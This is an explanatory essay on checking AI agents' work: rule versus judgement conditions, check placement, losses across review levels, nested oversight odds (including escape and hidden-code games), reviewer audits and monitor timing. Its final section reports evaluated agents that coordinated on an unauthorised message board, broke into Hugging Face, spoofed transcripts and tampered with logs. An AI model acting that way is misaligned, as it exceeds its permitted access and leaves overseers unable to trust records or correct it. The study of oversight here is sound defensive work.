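A program can check "Amounts are whole cents" because its meaning is fixed before anybody writes any code. "The design is coherent" gets its meaning only when somebody judges a particular design. Legal scholars call the first kind of requirement a rule and the second a standard, though software teams use "standard" more broadly. The distinction depends on when the meaning is settled, not on how hard the requirement is to apply. Checking a rule can be tedious, and a breach of a standard can be obvious to anyone who reads the work.

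Many requirements have one part that a program can check and another that needs judgment. If a firm must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days, a program can compare the dates but can't tell whether a conflict is material. A program that checks only whether a disclosure was made on time would approve cases in which nobody has assessed whether the conflict is material.

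Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, tested whether models can tell which conditions a fixed procedure could settle and which need judgement. Four models classified 832 single conditions, including parts of the EU's AI Act, guidance from a US financial regulator and the rules of a working credit agent. The models agreed almost perfectly on clear cases, with a kappa of 0.92 to 0.99 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). On regulatory text, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50.

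| Model | Regulations: judgement conditions called checkable | Regulations: checkable conditions called judgement | Credit agent: judgement conditions called checkable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1% | 74% | 71% |
| Claude Opus | 6% | 54% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet | 22% | 12% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37% | 24% | 46% |

Three of these figures are derived from the precision and coverage that Rhodes reports. Treating a condition as a matter of judgement when a program could check it wastes money on a judge. The opposite mistake is worse, because a program then approves something that nobody has judged. GPT-4o was the most cautious model on regulations but the least cautious on the credit agent's rules, so a team can't assume that a model that is cautious on one set of rules will be cautious on another.

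The high error rates for the credit agent are based on only 24 conditions, and 20 of those came from rules that their owner grades partly by program and partly by judgement. Another language model supplied the correct answers for the regulations. Rhodes repeated the test on 53 rules that a person had sorted, and the models disagreed about as much, but this time they all erred towards judgement. The four models are also old. A small reasoning model he added later made the dangerous error on 92% of the credit agent's judgement conditions, but that result is weak evidence about the strongest current models.

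A model can mistake some conditions for ones that a database lookup could check. One rule forbade the agent to set the customer_consent_logged field to true without explicit consent. A program can read that field, but the agent writes it, so the program would only confirm what the agent wrote. A sound check needs evidence that the agent can't write, such as a record made by the system through which the customer gave consent.

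Comparing a program's verdicts with a judge's doesn't solve the problem, because the judge may miss the same things the models miss. Rhodes found that programs which had agreed with a judge on some cases tended to agree with it on new ones too, but this agreement was weak evidence that the condition was really checkable. He then tried a stricter test, in which a program had to rely on fields the agent can't write, change its verdict when somebody changed the relevant facts, and keep it when somebody only reworded the record. The test accepted 20 of the credit agent's 73 conditions, 3 of them wrongly. Accepting every condition that all four models called checkable gave 41, with 7 wrong, so the stricter test saved about half as much work for almost the same error rate.

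More detailed instructions made the models agree more often on regulations, but they were right in only 58% of the cases where they newly agreed. When the instructions used different but equally correct examples, the models were right in 76% of such cases.

For a single company's rules file, a person can avoid most of this by sorting the requirements once, in advance. The billing team can have a program check that amounts are in whole cents. It can also turn part of "coherent design" into a rule that a program can check, such as allowing only ledger.py to write to the ledger. But code could follow that rule and still be badly designed, so an agent should also review the design, and the team should treat its findings as opinions. A person still has to decide what customers are owed and confirm that the checks test for it.

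### Where to put the expensive checks

A type check takes almost no compute, so a team can run one after every edit. *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (2026), a survey of agent workflows, describes systems that check formats before they start an expensive step. Where a team places a check matters more if the check needs a model. Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) found in *Sherlock* that one such check could multiply a step's time by up to 28.9 and its cost by up to 53.2.

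To find out which steps most need checking, one study deliberately damaged one step at a time and ran the rest of the workflow as usual. It changed the step's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output with a faulty one, then measured the step's vulnerability as the average loss in final accuracy. Across more than 100 workflows and 15,000 runs, faults in the last step did the most harm because no later step could correct them. Faults in the first step came next, since a misreading there can spread through the rest of the workflow. Among the steps in between, those that combined many inputs were the most vulnerable, while the number of later steps that used a result made little difference.

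Sherlock therefore checks the last step, then the first, then the steps with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. It also chooses the kind of check for each step by

utility = gain in accuracy − λ × cost

where λ expresses how much accuracy the user demands for each unit of cost. Suppose a short critique adds 10 points of accuracy for 2 cents and a debate between models adds 12 points for 10 cents. If λ is one point per cent, the critique is worth 8 and the debate 2. If λ is 0.1, the debate wins by 11 to 9.8.

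Sherlock starts the next steps while a check is still running and undoes them if the check changes the result, which cut total time by up to 48.7%. Ro and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 18.3% over no verification, at 26% less cost than an earlier method that searches for a good workflow. All the checks in their experiments were model judgements, and the main worker was a small model from 2024, so the size of the gain and the ranking of steps may not hold for current agents or for tests that a program runs.

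*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026), a newer study of coding agents, also supports checking near the end. An agent compared several possible actions, either at every step or only at the steps that close out the work. It solved 76.6% of the tasks at 1.29 times the normal cost when it checked only the closing steps, which were 4% of the total, and 76.0% at 2.32 times the normal cost when it checked every step. Checking at fixed intervals did worse than checking the closing steps.

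They then trained a small model to score each action the agent proposes and ask for alternatives only when the score is low. It intervened in 3.4% of steps and raised the share of solved tasks from 75.5% to 77.2%, at 1.09 times the cost. That is about nine more tasks out of 500, which is close to the variation between runs, and the cost excludes running the small model. With the same small model untrained, the share was 76.9%. The evidence that this method costs less than checking every step is much stronger than the evidence that it solves more tasks than checking nothing.

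Both studies count every failed task equally, but a billing company can't treat all failures alike. A refund may go out in the middle of a workflow, where Sherlock's ranking gives a check low priority. PolicyGuard's approach fits better there because it checks every database change before the change is made. The company also shouldn't let the agent continue until that check finishes, because a payment, unlike a draft, may be impossible to take back.

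## What is lost between levels of review, and what can the person at the top still know?

A team can add another level of review when one doesn't seem enough. In the billing example, a lead reviewer could check the first reviewer's verdict, and a third agent could check the lead's, before the developer heard anything. Each added level gives better protection against bad refunds, because any level can stop a defect. But information reaches the developer less reliably the more levels there are, because every one of them has to pass it on.

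### What an extra level buys

Suppose each level catches 60% of the defects that reach it. One level lets 40% through, two let 16%, and three let 6.4% (0.4³). This assumes that every level reads the work for itself. A reviewer that can see an earlier approval may accept it without checking the work. If the second and third levels accept the earlier verdict half the time and do their own review otherwise, each lets through 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 70% of the defects that reach it. The three levels together then let through 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 19.6%, which is more than the 16% that two independent levels let through.

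Shared blind spots make it even worse. The last column of this table adds the earlier assumption that every reviewer misses half the defects 10% of the time and the other half 70% of the time.

| Levels | Every level reviews independently | Later levels accept the earlier verdict half the time | The same, with shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 16% | 28% | 32.5% |
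| 3 | 6.4% | 19.6% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 2.6% | 13.7% | 22.3% |

In many systems, the later levels only judge the findings from the level below. They can remove false alarms, but they can't catch a defect that the first reviewer missed. If the first reviewer catches 60% of defects, at least 40% get through. If two later levels then each reject 10% of the real findings by mistake, the catch rate drops to 48.6%.

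*Cross-Context Verification* (Song, 2026) describes a small pilot with levels of this kind. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed three pieces of work, each with five planted errors, and reported 15 problems. The same model, acting as a "verifier", saw each finding with the reasoning behind it and had to confirm or reject it. A "director" then accepted or rejected the confirmed findings. The verifier confirmed all 15 and the director accepted them all, so the F1 score stayed at 0.329, which implies that only about five findings matched a planted error. Some of the others may have been real problems that nobody planted, but the verifier gave confident, detailed reasons for agreeing even with the doubtful ones.

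Song concludes that verification by language models works only if each stage judges without seeing earlier conclusions. The pilot can't support such a strong claim, because it never tested a verifier that couldn't see those conclusions. The model might have agreed for some other reason, such as the wording of its instructions. In a later paper, Song notes that the pilot comes from a preprint that wasn't peer reviewed and declines to rely on its conclusions.

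The main study in *Cross-Context Verification* used three analyst agents to look for signs that a model had memorised the answers to coding problems, and none could see the others' conclusions. One analyst attributed a problem to a faulty test. Another went back to the raw results and noticed that the model had also memorised an answer, though not the official one. An analyst who had read the first explanation might well not have checked the raw results.

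A higher level of review can do more than approve what the level below sends it, as the developer who rebuilt Cloudflare's reviewer found after changing the second check. But a team should look at how often each level disagrees with the one below, because a level that has never rejected anything is probably adding only cost.

### What gets lost on the way up

The person at the top may read only a report on other reports, not the work or the findings. If each report keeps 90% of what that person would want to know, 66% is left after four levels (0.9⁴). At 80%, 41% is left.

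Information can be lost between levels of review even when every report is true. Suppose the billing reviewer reports that refunds round down and that the rules file has no rule on rounding. The orchestrator reports that the reviewer raised a rounding question and the worker answered it. The lead agent reports that refunds are finished and have passed review. The developer never learns that there was a choice to make about who keeps the two thirds of a cent left over from rounding.

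The 90% figure is only an illustration. Real losses probably aren't random, because an agent tends to leave out whatever it considers settled. A mistake an agent is confident about is therefore especially likely to be left out of its report.

Economists have modelled a similar loss in companies. In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), Oliver Williamson asked why firms don't grow without limit. In his model, only a fraction α of a subordinate's work serves the superior's aims, and this loss compounds from level to level. If each manager has s subordinates and the firm has n levels, its output is proportional to

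(αs)ⁿ⁻¹

With five subordinates per manager and α = 0.9, another level gives the firm five times as many workers at the bottom but only 4.5 times the output. At some point the extra output no longer covers the extra wages, and the firm should stop growing.

Williamson's loss affects instructions on their way down, but reports also lose information on their way up. A system of agents has both kinds of loss, since an orchestrator's brief may also leave out part of what the developer wanted. Wages limit how many levels a company adds, but agents are much cheaper than managers, so a team could easily keep adding levels after the person at the top has lost track of the work.

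### Does an orchestrator contain errors?

Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compared a single agent with four kinds of team in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025). They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement with matched computing budgets. They report that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody compared their answers, but only 4.4-fold when a central orchestrator checked the results.

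Those numbers are estimates, based on the text the agents produced, of how much extra work coordination failures caused. They don't mean that the unchecked teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The arrangements differed much less in how many tasks they failed.

| Arrangement | Growth of errors in the record | Tasks failed | Turns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 53.4% | 7.2 |
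| Separate agents, answers joined unchecked | 17.2 | 63.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents that debate with one another | 7.8 | 52.3% | 26.1 |
| Agents under an orchestrator | 4.4 | 53.7% | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator, plus direct contact between agents | 5.1 | 54.8% | 44.3 |

By these averages, unchecked teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent. Elsewhere the paper gives the ratio for teams as roughly 1.1 to 1.3. Teams with an orchestrator failed less often than unchecked teams and about as often as a single agent, but they took nearly four times as many turns as the single agent.

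Error growth had no significant effect on performance once the researchers accounted for the other features of each arrangement (p = 0.66). However, each arrangement was given a single error-growth value for all task sets, so the analysis had little chance of separating the effect of error growth from the other differences between arrangements.

The effect behind these averages also varied widely between kinds of work. On financial analysis, the orchestrator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%, because separate agents could study company filings, news and operations at the same time. On a Minecraft planning task, where each step depends on the one before, the orchestrator cut the success rate from 57% to 28%.

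Although reports can lose information, an orchestrator that receives every agent's results can notice what one of them forgot. Errors in which agents failed to use something they had established earlier fell from 16% to 25% at baseline to 8.3% with an orchestrator. However, when the agents could also contact one another directly, misunderstandings and conflicts over who should do what rose from 1.8% to 12.4%.

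In a smaller test on web research, teams with strong subagents and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with the reverse, for all three companies' models. A strong model at the top may not make up for weak ones below it. The study used a single orchestrator and didn't test a second or third level of review.

### When every overseer has to succeed

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examines whether mistakes grow or shrink from one assistant to the next, a question Leike and colleagues had left open. It studies nested oversight, in which a weak but trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one. If that succeeds, people trust the stronger model and have it oversee the next. Every step has to succeed, unlike in a stack of reviewers, where one success is enough to stop a defect.

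They treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model that is trying to evade it, and they rate both with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the overseer's rating is G and the other model's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

With equal ratings, the overseer wins half the time. If it is 400 points behind, it wins 9% of the time. The chance that the whole chain succeeds is the product of the overseer's chances of winning at each level.

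Some tasks favour the overseer, so a model's rating in a given role can differ from its general ability. The table applies these formulas to a 400-point gap in general ability and assumes that both roles improve equally as models get more capable.

| Steps | Task favours neither side | Task favours the overseer by 400 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% |
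| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% |

Splitting oversight into more, smaller steps makes each game easier for the overseer to win, but each added step is another game that an overseer can lose. When the task favours the overseer, two steps work slightly better than one, but adding more lowers the overall chance of success. When the task favours neither side, any added step lowers that chance, because even an evenly matched overseer loses half its games.

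Engels and colleagues then measured how well real models played four such games. For a gap of 400 points, they estimate that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in a debate before a judge, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a search for malicious behaviour hidden in code, and 9.4% in a simulated attempt by an AI to escape. The rates fall further when the system at the top is stronger.

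The 10% for code comes from a game in which models were instructed to hide something, so it doesn't estimate how well agents review ordinary pull requests, where most defects are accidents. The programs were also short, and people could often spot the hidden behaviour easily. More capable models won more often because more of their malicious code worked, not because they were better at fooling the overseer. Still, the calculation undermines the hope that a long enough chain of small steps must be safe. Whether it is safe depends on how strongly the task favours the overseer, which someone has to measure.

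### Who checks the reviewer?

A person who relies on the top reviewer needs to know how often it is wrong. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, argues that measuring this leads to an infinite regress. The team needs the right answers to compare with the reviewer's. Tests supply some, but they miss bugs, which is why the team wanted a reviewer. To get better answers, the team can write better tests, which is the problem it started with, or use a stronger reviewer, which it would then have to measure too.

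A pilot in the same paper shows how this can happen. Three Claude models voted on whether short programs contained bugs. They flagged 5% of the supposedly correct solutions in one well-known collection of problems and 42% in another. Kadaboina looked at the disputed cases and found that some of the solutions had real defects that the tests had missed. The models were right to flag those solutions, though the usual scoring counts every such flag as a false alarm. Nobody else judged the disputed cases, and the prompt was chosen partly on the same problems, so the pilot can't show how much of the difference between the two rates comes from faulty solutions.

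Kadaboina's solution is to take models out of the judgement wherever possible. Each claim comes with a record of its source, which an ordinary program can look up again. If an agent claims the ledger contains a refund of 1333 cents, the program fetches the entry and compares the numbers. This ends the regress only for facts a program can look up. Kadaboina leaves questions of judgement, such as whether the customer should have received that amount, to the people who audit the decision.

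A more general answer is for people to audit a random sample of the reviewer's verdicts, spending far more time on each change than a normal review allows. The team can then estimate roughly how often the reviewer is wrong, which is all it needs to know for most purposes. It would need an endless chain of reviewers, each checking the last, only if it had to be certain of every verdict.

Suppose agents review 1,000 changes and flag 100, of which 60 contain real defects. Engineers then spend an hour on each of 100 changes picked at random from the 900 approved, and find defects in four. That suggests about 36 defective changes among the 900, so the agents' catch rate is 60 out of 96, or about 63%. With such a small sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 86%.

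The engineers will miss some defects too. If they notice only 60% of the defective changes they read, the four they found suggest that the sample contained nearly seven, and the agents' catch rate is closer to 50%. The team can estimate how much its engineers miss by planting known defects in the sample. That estimate is imperfect too, so the regress remains, but the team can quantify the remaining uncertainty. Customer complaints and production failures also reveal some defects without any reviewer.

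Audits are worst at catching rare, catastrophic defects. If one approved change in 1,000 contains such a defect, a random sample of 100 has about a 90% chance of including none. A team should therefore sample payment and login code much more heavily than internal dashboards. Agents shouldn't choose the sample, and the engineers should judge each change before they see the agents' verdict.

### What the human reviewer reads, and when

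Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, suggest why the order matters for people. They apply methods from safety engineering, which look for accidents that can happen even when every part works as designed. They study an imaginary but typical AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that uses a coding agent on its own software.

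At this company, a human reviewer receives the agent's explanation with the code and reads it before the code or alongside it. Carlucci and colleagues expect the reviewer to confirm that the code does what the agent intended, instead of working out independently what it does. They think this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. Showing the evidence before the argument, as proposed earlier for reviewer agents, should work for people too.

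Timing causes a separate problem. The company also has a monitor that reads records of the agent's sessions and scores them for risk. According to Carlucci and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that happens after a session ends, so the score may arrive after somebody has merged the change. If an alert takes 30 minutes and the billing program sends refunds every 15, wrong refunds can go out twice before anybody hears about them. Such a monitor helps people find out what happened, but it shouldn't count as a level of review before the merge.

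Levels that look separate can also weaken together. The same policies determine what the agent may do, which changes need a review and what triggers an alert. People make exceptions to save time, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and keep the same number of reviewers as the number of changes grows. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all weaken the checks. Three independent levels that each miss 40% of defects let 6.4% through. If each drifts to missing 60%, they let 21.6% through, more than three times as much, even though the company still has three levels. A new model can have a similar effect immediately if the monitor was tuned to the old one.

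Carlucci and colleagues also found that the public documents name someone with the authority to expand an agent's use but no one with the authority to restrict it. Companies may well have such a person without saying so publicly.

These hazards are possible, but there is no evidence yet of how often they occur. Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's operations, and they used language models to suggest some of the patterns. They recommend that companies regularly give auditors figures such as the delay between an alert and a response, the number of agent-written changes relative to reviewers' capacity, and the quality of a sample of reviews. A one-off description of the safeguards wouldn't reveal a gradual decline.

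### What did the supervisor actually see?

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes an operator who had to supervise coding agents without being able to read their code. She had no formal training in software engineering, but she used the agents to build a system that handles scheduling, payroll and notes for a healthcare practice. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

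One agent wrote the code and another reviewed it in a fresh session. Occasionally, the operator had new agents audit larger parts of the system. For hard decisions, she consulted models from several companies without showing any of them the others' answers. The agents couldn't reach the practice's live data. They could propose rules for later sessions, but she decided which ones to keep. Nothing went live until she had tried it in a private copy and approved it.

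This worked well for anything she could see for herself, such as whether a page behaved as she wanted. The clearest failures were in things she knew about only from reports:

- Several monitors checked that steps in the backup process had taken place, but not that a usable backup existed.
- An audit stopped running, and nothing reported a failure.
- Another report calculated its pass rate from only those checks that had returned a result. If 20 out of 100 checks never start and 78 of the other 80 pass, a report like this shows 97.5%, although only 78% of the checks have passed.
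- A monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the system.

The last failure did the most damage, and it came from a safeguard, the automatic repair. Without that repair, the same mistake would have produced a false alarm.

Ferris and Bonilla conclude that a person who delegates supervision has to ask what the supervisor observed, what its output supports, and what authority follows from that. For example, a backup monitor may have observed only that a copying job finished. That doesn't show that anyone could recover the data, so the monitor shouldn't have the authority to delete older backups. A program could test recovery by restoring the backup on a spare machine and comparing the records with the originals.

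A reviewer agent's approval covers only what the agent checked. If the billing reviewer opened refunds.py but not ledger.py, its approval supports a claim about the refund function but not about what the customer receives. The person at the top can't tell from the word "approved" which of these claims it supports. The reviewer's list of what it checked should therefore reach that person, and the report should count any check that didn't run as missing.

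The operator also became suspicious of her own tests. "I don't trust a test just because it passes," she told the researchers. She asked for known failures to be recreated to see whether the tests would catch them. Someone who can't read code can still ask for this and understand the result.

Ferris and Bonilla also compared her list of checks with four outside security sources that she hadn't used in making it. Her checks covered 69 of the 84 items. This shows that she had thought of most recognised concerns, but not that the checks worked or the system was secure.

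The study covers one operator and one system, with no comparison, so it can't show that her arrangement reduced defects. Her reviewers and her coding agent also came from the same model family. But the failures did happen, and one case is enough to show that a reassuring report can come from a check that covered the wrong thing or never ran.

### A record too long for people to read

Sometimes people have to work out afterwards what a large group of agents did. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two were from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

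Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same title, writes that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used a message board that nobody had authorised. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that there were more than 70,000 messages and that 700 agents took part in the attack. About 500 of the agents on the board didn't join the attack.

At 30 seconds a message, one person would need about 580 hours to read the whole board. Three people each working eight hours a day for six days would have 144 hours in total, so an account of the whole exchange has to rest on searches, samples or a model's summaries. Anyone who relies on a model's summaries is in the same position as the developer at the top of the billing system, and can test them the same way, by reading some of the transcripts in full and comparing.

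That comparison shows whether a summary matches the transcript, but not whether the transcript is true, so even a faithful summary could mislead its reader. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, and Greenblatt writes that agents tried to tamper with logs. To find out what happened, an investigator needs records that the agents couldn't write to, such as logs kept by the company under attack.

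The agents' motives are harder to establish than their number. The investigators inferred that the agents were trying to understand how the evaluation scored them. Messages can support this inference, but they are the agents' own account of their reasons, and some of the record was false.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI defined which days belonged to the incident, and it could redact the report. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Readers can't see what was removed, so they have to trust the investigators on this.

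The incident also shows that reviewers may fail because agents coordinate with one another, a possibility that the arithmetic of separate mistakes leaves out.
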